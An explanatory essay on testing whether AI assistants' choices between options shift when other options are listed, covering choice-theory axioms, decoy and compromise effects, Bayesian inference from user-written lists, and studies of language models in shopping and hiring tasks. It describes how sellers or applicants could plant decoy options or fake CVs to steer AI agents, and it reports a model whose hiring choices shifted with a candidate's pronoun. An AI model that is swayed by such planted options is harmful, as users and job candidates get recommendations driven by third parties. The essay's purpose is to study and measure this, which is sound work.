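# Testing whether AI models respond rationally or exploitably to the options users offer

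## What the tests are meant to tell apart

Tests of option-set dependence examine whether an AI model's preference between two options changes when other options are listed beside them, and whether that change is reasonable. They draw on the economics of choice, where economists long treated such changes as irrational, and on the study of communication, where listeners routinely learn something from what a speaker chooses to mention. The tests are relevant to AI assistants, which are programs built on language models that people ask to pick a product, plan a trip or sort a message into a category. An assistant receives its options as text in the same request as the question, and often someone other than the user has helped put the list together.

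Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to choose between a fast train at 90 euros and a slow coach at 30 euros, and the assistant picks the train. In a second version of the request, the list also includes a night bus, and the assistant picks the coach. Adding an option that the assistant doesn't choose has reversed its ranking of the other two.

Switching from the train to the coach when the user lists a night bus may be a reasonable inference about the user. Someone who lists a night bus is probably willing to lose a night's sleep to save money and would therefore prefer the coach to the train. An assistant that stuck with the train would miss a fairly clear hint. But the switch may also be a weakness. If the assistant's ranking of train and coach changes with whatever else is on the list, a coach company can sell more coach tickets without cutting its price by getting a night bus listed,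 and the user gets a different recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with the user.

Both accounts predict the same switch, so observing it does not show which is right. The question may remain even as models improve. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how contextual cues change the choices of 12 language models. It found that this sensitivity stays high in the most advanced models and can grow when a model reasons step by step before answering.

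### Consistency between one list and another

The options a model is given in one request are its *option set*, which economists call a "menu". The travel assistant's switch violates the oldest standard for judging such switches, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires that the relative standing of two options not depend on which other options are present.

Theorists also use narrower conditions on what an agent picks from sets of different sizes. *Contraction consistency*, which Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as property α, requires that an option chosen from a large set is still chosen from any smaller set that contains it. An assistant that picks the coach from a list of train, coach and night bus must still pick the coach when the night bus is removed. The travel assistant violates this condition because it does not. *Expansion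 consistency*, or property γ, requires that an option chosen from each of several sets is also chosen from the set that combines them. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences* gives the example of a teacher who is among a university's best in classical logic and also among its best in non-classical logic, and so must be among its best logic teachers.

These conditions deal in outright choices. A language model that receives the same request many times may pick the train on some occasions and the coach on others, so a test usually needs a standard for probabilities. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied one in 1959. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, state *Luce's choice axiom* as follows. Each option i has a fixed positive strength v_i, and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total strength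 in that set:

P(i | S) = v_i / Σ v_j, with the sum running over every option j in S.

Dividing the formula for the train by the formula for the coach cancels the total and leaves the ratio of their two fixed strengths. A third option can't change that ratio, and this property is the probabilistic form of IIA.

Say the assistant picks the train 70 percent of the time and the coach 30 percent. The *odds* of train against coach are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.85 nats. Now suppose the night bus is added to the list and the assistant picks it 10 percent of the time. Luce's axiom requires the other 90 percent to divide in the same ratio as before, which gives the train 63 percent and the coach 27 percent. The train's share falls by seven points, but the odds are still 0.63/0.27, or about 2.33, so the log-odds do not change. *A Characterization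 of the Luce Choice Rule* expresses the axiom as a product, in which the train's probability on the long list equals its probability on the short list times the probability of choosing either the train or the coach from the long list, here 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

For this reason, researchers track the *log-odds shift*, the change in log-odds between two options from one list to another, rather than the change in either option's share. If the train had dropped to 36 percent and the coach had risen to 54, the log-odds would have gone from 0.85 to −0.41, a shift of about −1.25 nats. Much smaller shifts can matter when software acts on the probabilities. Rajput and colleagues calculate that a shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 0.70 to roughly 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction.

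Luce's axiom is too strict in at least one case, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960 and which transport researchers call the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a user is choosing between a train and a coach, and the same coach is then listed a second time under another ticket seller's name. With strengths of 7 for the train and 3 for each coach listing, the axiom lowers the train's probability from 70 percent to 7/13, about 54 percent, although the user has gained no new way to travel. It seems more sensible to leave the train at 70 percent and split the remaining 30 between the two listings. Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, in which people discard options feature by feature, predicts this. The log-odds of the train against the original listing then rise by ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A large violation of IIA can therefore be the right answer even when the list gives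 no information about the user, and a test that adds near-copies of an existing option must allow for this.

### Sensible violations

People can have good reason to change their choice when they are offered more options, because the new options can give them relevant information. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an example that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. A restaurant customer is offered steak or fish and orders fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the customer switches to steak. This violates contraction consistency, but the customer has a good reason: he likes steak only from a kitchen that knows how to cook it, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails. Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) has a similar case, in which a woman accepts coffee with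 a man she has just met, but decides to go home when he also offers marijuana, because she has learned something about him from the offer.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this menu-dependent information and distinguish it from menu-dependent criteria. Their example of the latter, also from Sen, is a guest offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He takes a pear because it is rude to take the only fruit of its kind, but he would have taken an apple had there been two. He would learn nothing about how the first apple tastes from seeing a second. His standard of good manners refers to the tray itself, whereas the customer's standard, a well-cooked steak, does not refer to the menu.

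The travel case is like the steak case, except that the restaurant customer learns about the food and chooses for himself, while the assistant chooses for someone else. The assistant can learn from the night bus about that person's wants, since the train is as fast and as expensive as before. Requests can also include menu-dependent criteria. If a user asks for "the middle option on price" and the night bus is cheaper than the coach, adding it makes the coach the correct answer without any inference about thrift. A test of what a model infers from the options should avoid such requests.

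Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Defenders of the consistency conditions reply that the conditions were only ever meant for changes to the set of options that leave the chooser's information unchanged. In their notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff are wary of this reply. They say it is unclear how to identify such cases without relying on criteria of the same type as the disputed conditions, and that this defence can end up protecting the conditions from every counterexample.

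That worry applies with some force to AI models. No model can fail a test that excuses any shift by assuming the model must have inferred something about the user, but if every shift counts as a failure, even a rational listener fails. To avoid both problems, testers can commit to a *predicted shift* before looking at the model's answers, which is the shift a rational listener should make according to a stated account of how the options came about. The model's actual shift can then match the prediction, overshoot it, fall short or go the wrong way. The prediction serves as Sen's outside standard, so the test's reliability depends on the account used to make it.

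### Four changes to a list

An *informative addition* is an option that is more likely to appear under some user intentions than under others. The night bus is one when the user types it in, at least if the user is a *cooperative speaker*, someone who chooses which options to list to help the assistant understand what they want. People short of money are more likely to list a night bus than people in a hurry, so the assistant should shift somewhat towards the coach.

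An *irrelevant addition* is equally likely whatever the user wants. For example, if a booking site appends the night bus to every search on a route, hurried and thrifty users send identical lists. The night bus is then no evidence of which kind of user is searching, so the predicted shift is zero. Models do shift in such cases. Rajput and colleagues had a commercial model, which returns a probability for each label on a list, sort texts such as customers' messages to a bank. They compared its log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one before and after adding a label from an unrelated field, such as a news topic. The added label received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. In the two main collections of texts, it still moved the log-odds by a root-mean-square average of 0.20 to 0.23 nats, somewhat more than the 0.15 to 0.17 nats by which repeated runs differed anyway.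 *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the exercise with an open model and found that IIA failed for both of the models it tested. Because the researchers supplied the labels in these studies, the results are good evidence that shifts occur without any user intending them, but little evidence of how an assistant handles a list that a user wrote.

In an *adversarial inclusion*, someone adds an option to steer the choice rather than to express what the user wants. For example, the coach company might pay to list a night bus that is slower and more expensive than the coach but cheaper than the train. The night bus is a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Experiments have shown that decoys change people's choices. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) includes decoys among the ways others could exploit AI shopping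 agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) anticipates sellers using their own AI agents to tailor product listings to the habits of the agents that buy.

*Reordering* changes only the sequence of the options, so IIA doesn't cover it. An assistant could keep its odds steady as options are added or removed at the bottom of the list and still favor whatever is at the top. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, shopping agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the display 77 percent of the time. The figure comes from tests of 2025 models in ACES, the environment from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. Order also complicates the study of additions, because inserting a night bus at the top of the list moves the train and the coach down one place each. Unless the experimenter controls for position, the measured shift combines the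 effects of the new option and the changed positions.

### Where the options came from

The words "night bus" are the same in all these cases, but the *origin of the option set* differs. The set may come from the user, a piece of software, a random draw or an interested third party. A change to the set that is informative under one origin can be uninformative under another.

A list's origin does not always determine whether it is informative, though. Software can produce an informative list, as when a booking site shows night buses only to people who have set a low price limit. If a user pastes in every result from a search, the list is uninformative even though it came from the user. The order of the options can also be informative when people write a list by hand and start with their favourite, but not when a program has sorted it alphabetically.

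In an experiment, a researcher may draw the options at random and then place them after a sentence such as "I'm deciding between these". The options then hold no information about any real user, but the prompt doesn't mention the draw, and most people who write that sentence have picked the options themselves. If the options shift the model's recommendation, the shift could therefore be a reasonable response to the request as worded. To count it as an error, the researcher would have to state in the prompt where the options came from, or show that the shift is larger than a user's own list would justify.

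There are three views of what a good assistant should do. The first is that it should ignore the night bus and rank the train and coach the same way whoever wrote the list. Software that compares a model's probabilities across different lists already relies on this assumption. The second is that it should learn from the list, as buyers do in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008). Those buyers break the textbook rules of choice rationally, because they can infer something relevant to their decision from the range of products on sale. The third view is *vigilance*, which means that how much the assistant learns from the options should depend on the competence and motives of whoever supplied them. It should learn a good deal from a night bus the user added and very little from one the coach company added.

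## The view that irrelevant options should change nothing

Once a user's priorities are settled, the train and the coach each have a fixed value to that user, and adding a night bus to the list changes neither value. An assistant that knows both values can rank the two without reading the rest of the list. If the night bus is worse than both, the assistant should discard it and choose as before. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) describe a rational agent as one that picks the item with the highest intrinsic value. No fixed order of preference can therefore explain an agent that picks A over B but picks B when C is also available.

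People often fall short of this standard. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma sold more of its bread maker after it introduced a larger and more expensive one, although the original's price and quality had not changed. In the paper's economic model, such sensitivity can hurt buyers even when the list is honest. A shopper who compares a high-quality product with a low-quality one buys the better product. An AI assistant then recommends the two products that are truly best for this shopper, the same high-quality product and a middling one. Next to the middling product, the high-quality one seems to cost too much for its extra quality, so the shopper buys the middling one and can lose more in quality than they save in price. An AI agent that buys the product of highest true value avoids this mistake, but it doesn't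 guarantee a better deal, because sellers adjust their prices. In the model, shoppers who undervalue quality hold some prices down, and an agent that values quality fully can let those prices rise.

The other argument for invariance is that if an assistant's ranking depends on the list, anyone who can add an option for free can steer it. In the earlier travel example, adding the night bus raised the coach's share of recommendations from 30 to 54 percent. Over 1,000 requests, the coach company would sell 540 tickets instead of 300, earning an extra 7,200 euros. Users would struggle to notice, since each sees only one list. The train operator would then have a reason to plant options of its own, and lists would fill with products that nobody is meant to buy.

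Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, describe a similar incentive for job applicants, who could send an AI recruiter a real CV and a fake, slightly worse one to make the real one look better. If many applicants did this, the pool would grow while its average quality fell. An applicant's old CV can also make the current one look better by accident if an employer's database holds both.

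### Attraction, compromise and regularity

Valkanova and Yordanov use a nursing example to show the two best-known ways an added option can change a choice. In the example, an employer wants experience in both clinical decision-making and patient care and values them equally.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
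| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |
| Extreme candidate | 1 year | 8 years |

The target and the competitor are evenly matched. The decoy is worse than the target on both counts but beats the competitor on patient care. The *attraction effect* occurs when adding the decoy makes the recruiter more likely to choose the target.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this reversal can arise when a chooser ranks the options on each attribute and combines the rankings. Suppose a recruiter adds each candidate's ranks on two qualifications. With two candidates, each comes first on one qualification and second on the other, so both have a total of three. The decoy comes last on clinical decision-making, which leaves the other candidates' ranks there unchanged, but it comes second on patient care and pushes the competitor down to third. The competitor's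 total rises to four while the target's stays at three, so the target gets the job even though neither candidate's experience has changed.

The *compromise effect* occurs when an option becomes more popular because a new option puts it in the middle. If the recruiter adds the extreme candidate instead of the decoy, the target is in the middle on both qualifications, and none of the three candidates is inferior. Adding up ranks can't explain the effect, since all three have a total of four, so it must have some other cause, such as a dislike of extremes.

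Attraction breaks a condition called *regularity*, which requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. For an option i in a set S and a new option j,

P(i | S ∪ {j}) ≤ P(i | S).

Regularity is weaker than IIA. In the red bus/blue bus case, the second coach listing takes share only from the first, which breaks IIA but not regularity because no existing option gains share. If the night bus left the train with 40 percent and the coach with 30, the log-odds between them would fall from 0.85 to 0.29 nats, again breaking IIA without raising either share. The coach's rise from 30 to 54 percent does break regularity. A test that counts only such rises will miss many smaller distortions.

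### Decoy tests from 2023 to 2025

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of instructions and suitable responses, makes language models more biased. They gave models a choice between two phones, cars, frying pans or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, and then added a decoy. They used every order of the options. The score was the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so a positive score is an attraction effect. They compared T5 and Mistral with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, and compared DaVinci, an early GPT-3 model, with its more heavily trained successors, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. They also tested GPT-4, which saw one unrelated example question before answering.

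| Model | Score when the target is the expensive option | Score when the target is the cheap option |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

GPT-4's score of 0.38 is large, but nine of the 16 scores are negative. DaVinci's are negative because it almost always chose the last option on the list. A model that always does this, ignoring price and quality, picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. DaVinci-003 may therefore score higher than DaVinci as much because it lost this habit as because it became more sensitive to decoys. Flan-T5 already chose the expensive option nearly every time, so its score in that column could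 hardly rise. It fell because the model sometimes switched to the decoy, which was worse and cost even more. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies bias. Their results support this less clearly for decoys than for the other two biases they tested, a preference for certain gains and a tendency to accept believable conclusions.

The hiring experiment gives more consistent results. Valkanova and Yordanov told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter who judges candidates solely on skills and experience. They tested six jobs, including welder and social psychologist, with the candidates in every possible order. For GPT-3.5 they read the probability of each choice directly from the model, and for GPT-4 they collected 100 answers per order. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to hire the target for all six jobs and GPT-4 for five, and the average increase was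 larger for GPT-4. GPT-4's exception was the mechanical engineer job, but the target gained significantly there too once the decoy held the same degree. In one ordering of the nurses, the decoy raised GPT-4's probability of hiring the target from close to zero to almost one.

The direction of the effect was also fairly predictable. A decoy that was worse than the competitor but not worse than the target helped the competitor, while a candidate who was worse than both had little effect. This matters for the exploitation argument because an applicant who plants a fake CV needs to know whom it will help. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker signs.

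Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the models a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and advised the recruiter to compare candidates in pairs and ignore anyone whom another candidate beats on every qualification. The warning didn't significantly change either model's average bias. GPT-4's bias shrank or reversed for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but grew slightly for other jobs. An average over six jobs could hide a moderate benefit, but the warning clearly didn't eliminate the bias.

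Changing the decoy's gender, which the prompt conveyed only through "his" or "her", changed GPT-3.5's decisions significantly. The decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender, and in two jobs a male decoy made the model less likely to hire a female target who was better qualified than him. GPT-4 showed no significant difference overall, although the pronoun seemed to matter in three of the six jobs. GPT-3.5's behavior is hard to defend as a sensible inference, because the pronoun has no bearing on anyone's ability to do the job.

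The harm from these shifts is less obvious than the shifts themselves. In the four jobs where the prompt gives both qualifications in years, the target and the competitor each have nine years in total, so an employer who values the two qualifications equally loses nothing by hiring either candidate. But the competitor suffers, because a third person's application causes them to lose the job to someone no better qualified.

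In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked nine models for ratings rather than choices. The models rated the credibility of web articles about COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. Each set contained an accurate article, a target article with misinformation, and a third article that was either random or a more obviously false one on the target's subtopic. In sessions of four searches, with its earlier ratings still in view, GPT-4o rated the target higher beside the more obviously false article than beside the random one on all three topics. The ratings rose from 3.02 to 3.51, from 2.88 to 3.27 and from 3.29 to 3.62. When each search came in a fresh prompt, only one of the three increases was significant.

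Other models sometimes lowered the target's rating instead, as GPT-3.5 did on all three topics when it worked from fresh prompts. Liu and He also ran the experiment on 540 people and found no significant effect across all sessions. They found one in some subgroups, such as people who opened the decoy before the target on one topic, but with five groupings and three topics, a few significant results could easily be due to chance. The design also replaces a random article with the decoy instead of adding the decoy to the existing set, so GPT-4o's higher ratings could partly reflect the absence of the random article.

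Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for attraction, compromise and two further effects. In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles, as the second coach listing does. In the *repulsion effect*, an inferior option makes the one it resembles less popular. The models showed all four effects, although the pattern differed somewhat from the human one, and they remained sensitive to context when the researchers asked for suggestions or pros and cons instead of a decision. Itzhak and colleagues treat such effects as bias, but Xie and colleagues think the models can help with context-dependent decisions and with designing psychology experiments. That view is reasonable if the aim is to imitate human choosers, but it doesn't help a user whose assistant can be manipulated.

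### Newer models

The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies are now at least two years old, and several of the larger experiments on newer models varied something other than a decoy. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges affected the models' product choices more than people's. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* varied the reason for a purchase or the source of the money and found, for example, that every model was more likely to choose a premium product when the purchase was a special treat, which is arguably what the buyer would want.

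Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery store. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with step-by-step reasoning either off or set high. More reasoning made the agents less sensitive to preselected products but more sensitive to social influence. The greater sensitivity to social influence could be reasonable, since other people's choices can be evidence of quality. Still, the experiment gives little reason to assume that reasoning will make decoys harmless.

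Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bösch as showing that the decoy effect also occurs in agents that operate graphical interfaces. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested four language-model judges with near-copies of an existing answer, which is closer to the red bus/blue bus case. Added options probably still change the choices of some current models, but this evidence is too limited to predict how much a decoy will shift any one model's choices, or in which direction.

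Decades of published decoy experiments may also be in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce the textbook result from that data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) guards against this by using newly written product choices to test whether models that imitate particular people can predict how those people respond to the attraction and compromise effects.

### Numbers and pictures

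The attraction effect in humans may be narrower than its fame suggests. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, including attempts to replicate well-known results. The effect was significant in four of five cases where participants saw only numbers, such as a price and a quality score, and in two of five cases where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers. It never appeared in the 27 studies where people could taste, touch, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number.

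Some of the experiments changed only how the options looked. In one, participants chose between a safe gamble and a risky one. When they saw the chances of winning as numbers, a decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14 to 28 percent. When they saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, its share was almost the same with and without the decoy, at 24 and 26 percent. In another experiment, adding a poor television raised the share of a medium-quality one from 33 to 57 percent when participants read picture-quality scores. When they saw sample images instead, its share fell from 53 to 35 percent, although this drop was only marginally significant and did not recur in a larger follow-up. Frederick and colleagues conclude that the effect has doubtful practical value to sellers, since shoppers rarely choose from tables of numbers.

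Language models often see options in a format close to the one in which decoys affect people most. A shopping assistant, for example, typically receives prices, star ratings and delivery times as text. Decoys are a minor concern for someone walking around an electronics shop, but they could therefore be a larger one for software that reads product listings. Because the effect depends on format, a result from a table of years or prices may not carry over to an agent that looks at product photos, or to a recruiter model that reads full CVs. Valkanova and Yordanov themselves acknowledge the limit for full CVs.

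### What the chooser could have inferred

Even if the shifts are large and common, a shift doesn't by itself prove a fault, because none of these designs establishes that the added option was uninformative to the model. In their phone example, Itzhak and colleagues ask the model which brand it would choose, but don't tell it who the phone is for, what that person cares about or how those phones came to be on the list. The model has to infer these things, and the options are among its few clues. Similar inferences may explain some context effects in humans. Itzhak and colleagues note that their product questions have no "correct" answer.

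The problem remains if regularity is the standard, because an informative option can raise another option's share just as a decoy can. The snails raised steak's share in the restaurant, and a thrifty user's night bus would raise the coach's.

Testing only for complete reversals does not help either. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for language-model judges that replaces the third option, C, with D and leaves A and B in place. The judge fails if it prefers A to B before the swap and B to A after it. The number of options stays constant, but replacing a night bus with a first-class rail ticket could reveal as much about a traveler as adding the ticket would.

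The objection is weaker against the hiring experiment, because the prompt states what the employer wants and gives the two qualifications equal weight, so a third candidate reveals little about the employer. Valkanova and Yordanov's results are the best evidence in this group that a model's ranking can depend on the list for no good reason, and the clearest example is the effect of the pronoun on GPT-3.5. However, the prompt doesn't explain how the candidates reached the shortlist.

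A supporter of invariance can accept all this and still recommend ignoring the extra options. A user who wants to save money can easily tell the assistant so, but one whose list contains a planted night bus may never find out that it changed the recommendation. Ignoring the extra options loses some useful hints but protects against manipulation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much useful information users' lists contain that their instructions leave out.

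## The view that a good assistant learns from the options it is offered

On this view, the list of options is part of what the user has said. Someone who asks "train, coach or night bus?" has chosen to mention those three, and a human travel agent would probably notice. An assistant that gives the same recommendation whatever the list contains ignores evidence about the user. How much the list should change the recommendation depends on how strong that evidence is.

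### Menus that carry information

Sen gave the idea its best-known philosophical defence. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) recount his example of the woman who would accept an invitation to tea but declines when cocaine is also offered. The version by Bhattacharyya and colleagues uses coffee and marijuana instead. Sen says the longer menu has "epistemic value" for her.

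Bossert and Suzumura explain her choices by separating the items on the menu from the outcomes she cares about. "Tea" can mean tea in a home where people take cocaine or tea in a home where they don't. She likes tea in a drug-free home best, then staying at home, then tea in a home where people take cocaine, and cocaine least. When the acquaintance offers only tea, she can't tell which kind of home it is, and she goes if the chance of a pleasant afternoon outweighs the risk. The offer of cocaine rules out a drug-free home, so she stays at home, even though her ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed.

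Luce and Raiffa's restaurant customer, who switches from fish to steak on hearing that the restaurant serves snails, gets weaker evidence, because snails only make a good kitchen more likely. Invented figures show how it can still justify switching. Suppose he values a well-cooked steak at 10, a ruined one at 0 and the fish at 6 whether the kitchen is good or bad. He should order steak only if he thinks the kitchen is more than 60 percent likely to be good. He starts at 50 percent, so he orders fish. If 40 percent of good restaurants and 10 percent of poor ones serve snails, learning that this one does raises his estimate to 80 percent, so he should switch to steak.

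The original menu was also evidence of the restaurant's quality. With the same figures, 60 percent of good restaurants and 90 percent of poor ones serve no snails, so a complete menu without snails should have lowered his estimate that the restaurant was good from 50 percent to 40 percent.

Some philosophers reconcile such choices with the consistency conditions by redescribing the options, so that "tea when only tea is on offer" and "tea when cocaine is also on offer" count as different things. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this saves the conditions only trivially. After the redescription, neither menu contains the other, so contraction consistency does not apply. Testers likewise could not fault an AI assistant for inconsistency if they treated "the train beside a night bus" as a different option from "the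 train".

Of the three cases that Baccelli and Mongin examine, redescription works best in the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle about bets with unknown odds. They suggest this may be because the redescription there also restates the possible states of the world. The same approach suits the travel assistant, where the unknown state is what the user wants. The predicted shift then follows from how likely each list of options is, given each thing the user might want.

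### Buyers who learn from what shops stock

Economists have used this idea to explain the compromise effect. According to *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, Wernerfelt proposed in 1995 that the effect comes from rational inference. In his account, shoppers know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product fits those tastes, so they infer it from the range on sale.

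Suppose a hiker knows that she carries about as much as most people but has no idea how much a 30-litre rucksack holds. She takes the 30 in a shop that stocks 20, 30 and 40 litres, and the 40 in a shop that stocks 30, 40 and 50. Her choice between the 30 and the 40 reversed because of a third rucksack that she didn't buy. This violates IIA, but she chose well both times if the shops stock what local hikers need.

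In Kamenica's model, both the compromise effect and *choice overload*, in which people buy less when they have more to choose from, can arise among rational buyers. For example, if small ranges contain only the most popular products, someone who knows nothing about jam may do better picking at random from four jars than from forty. Bertini and Wathieu argue that shoppers also learn from a crowded range that other people care about differences in quality.

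Sellers can exploit these inferences. In Kamenica's model, a firm may stock a "premium loss leader", an expensive product meant to raise demand for its other products. Williams-Sonoma's larger bread maker, which increased sales of the original, may have worked this way.

Inference probably doesn't explain all the human evidence. Cunningham (2011) points out in *Comparisons and Choice* that many of these effects persist when experimenters draw the options at random, and that comparisons influence people even when they know the comparisons are uninformative. He suggests that people may be following a rule of thumb that works in most situations but doesn't account for some of what they know, such as how a particular list came about. *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* estimates that inference accounts for about two-thirds of the average effect for the products in its experiment.

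Cunningham's own model shows how easily the two explanations can lead to the same choice. In it, people who see larger values of some attribute, such as price, become less sensitive to differences in that attribute. Suppose that sensitivity depends on the average value on the list, as one version of the model assumes, and that the night bus costs 20 euros. Adding the bus lowers the average price from 60 euros to about 47 and raises the average travel time. The chooser then cares more about money and less about time, which favors the coach. An assistant with this habit would switch to the coach when a thrifty user's list justified it, but also when a program had added the bus.

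The market models also differ from the assistant's situation. A shop's range helps buyers learn which product suits them, whereas a user's list helps the assistant learn about the user. The shop's range is informative even if the shop has no wish to help, because it loses money on stock that nobody wants. A user's list is informative mainly because the user chooses the options to get a good recommendation.

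### What a night bus reveals about a traveler

To illustrate the travel assistant's inference, suppose that half of all users are budget-minded and better off with the coach, and half are time-minded and better off with the train. Everyone lists the train and the coach. A budget-minded user also lists the night bus with probability 0.6, and a time-minded user with probability 0.1.

Bayes' rule says how the assistant should update the odds that the user is budget-minded:

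P(budget | list) / P(time | list) = [P(budget) / P(time)] × [P(list | budget) / P(list | time)]

The odds start even. If the night bus is on the list, the last ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the probability that the user is budget-minded rises to 6/7, about 0.857. If the night bus is missing, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, about 0.44, and the probability falls to 0.308.

The assistant learns something even when a user doesn't list the night bus. About 35 percent of users list it and 65 percent don't, and the average of the two estimates, weighted by those shares, must equal the 50 percent the assistant started with. So if seeing the night bus raises the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate.

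A list with only the train and the coach is therefore not a neutral baseline. The log-odds of budget-minded against time-minded are about −0.81 nats for that list and 1.79 nats with the night bus, so adding the night bus shifts them by about 2.60 nats. A tester who assumed even odds for the two-option list would predict a shift of only 1.79 nats, and an assistant that made the correct inference would appear to overreact by 0.81 nats.

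With these figures, an assistant that ignores the list recommends the right option half the time. Learning from the list raises that to 75 percent, if the assistant recommends the coach when the night bus appears and the train when it doesn't.

The advantage disappears if the user's instructions already determine the best recommendation. Suppose the user has mentioned being in a hurry, which leaves only a 10 percent chance that they are budget-minded. Listing the night bus raises that chance to 40 percent, so the train is still the better recommendation. The log-odds shift between the two lists remains 2.60 nats because the starting odds cancel. A test that recorded only the assistant's final pick would show no reaction.

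The assistant also has to turn its beliefs about the user into an answer about the options. If the coach suits every budget-minded user and the train suits every time-minded one, an assistant that reports the probability that each option is best shifts its log-odds of coach against train by the same 2.60 nats. An assistant that names only the best option switches from the train to the coach.

More realistic assumptions make the predicted shift smaller. If the coach suits 90 percent of budget-minded users and 20 percent of time-minded ones, the shift is 1.73 nats. If the simple case holds except that the night bus, not the coach, is best for a third of the budget-minded users who list it, the shift is 2.20 nats.

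### When software writes the list

Now suppose software decides at random whether the night bus appears. Budget-minded and time-minded users see it equally often, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. The probability that the user is budget-minded stays at 0.5 with or without the night bus, and the predicted shift is zero. This holds whether the software adds the bus to 90 percent of lists or 1 percent, as long as the chance doesn't depend on the user.

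Often the assistant can't tell who wrote the list. Suppose it thinks the user and the software are equally likely to have written it, and that the software includes the night bus half the time. The night bus then appears with probability 0.55 for a budget-minded user and 0.30 for a time-minded one. Seeing it raises the probability of "budget-minded" to 0.647, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 0.391. The predicted shift is about 1.05 nats, so a shift of one nat may be reasonable when the prompt doesn't mention the list's origin.

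### What the order reveals

The same reasoning applies to the order of the options. Suppose budget-minded users list the coach before the train with probability 0.7, and time-minded users with probability 0.4. The ratio for a list that starts with the coach is 1.75, which raises the probability of "budget-minded" from 0.5 to 0.636. A list that starts with the train lowers it to 0.333. The log odds differ by about 1.25 nats between the two orders. If a program sorts the options alphabetically, the coach comes first for everyone and the probability stays at 0.5.

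An assistant could combine the two clues by multiplying their ratios. If the user lists the night bus and puts the coach first, this gives odds of 10.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.913. The calculation is correct only if the two clues are independent among users with the same priorities, and they may not be. Having just looked at cheap tickets might lead someone both to list the night bus and to put the coach first, and the assistant would then count one clue twice. Order is also more ambiguous than content, since some people save their favourite for last.

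### Predictions for the four changes

With the simplest version of these figures, the view makes the following predictions.

| Change | What the assistant knows | Predicted shift towards the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Informative addition | The user chose whether to list the night bus | 2.60 nats |
| Irrelevant addition | Software added the night bus at random | 0 |
| Adversarial inclusion | The coach company adds the night bus whoever is searching | 0 |
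| Adversarial inclusion | Nothing, so it assumes the user wrote the list | 2.60 nats |
| Reordering, from train first to coach first | The user chose the order | 1.25 nats |
| Reordering, from train first to coach first | A program chose the order | 0 |

An assistant can fail these tests by adjusting its odds too little or too much. One that keeps the same odds when a user adds the night bus would pass a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but here it falls 2.60 nats short.

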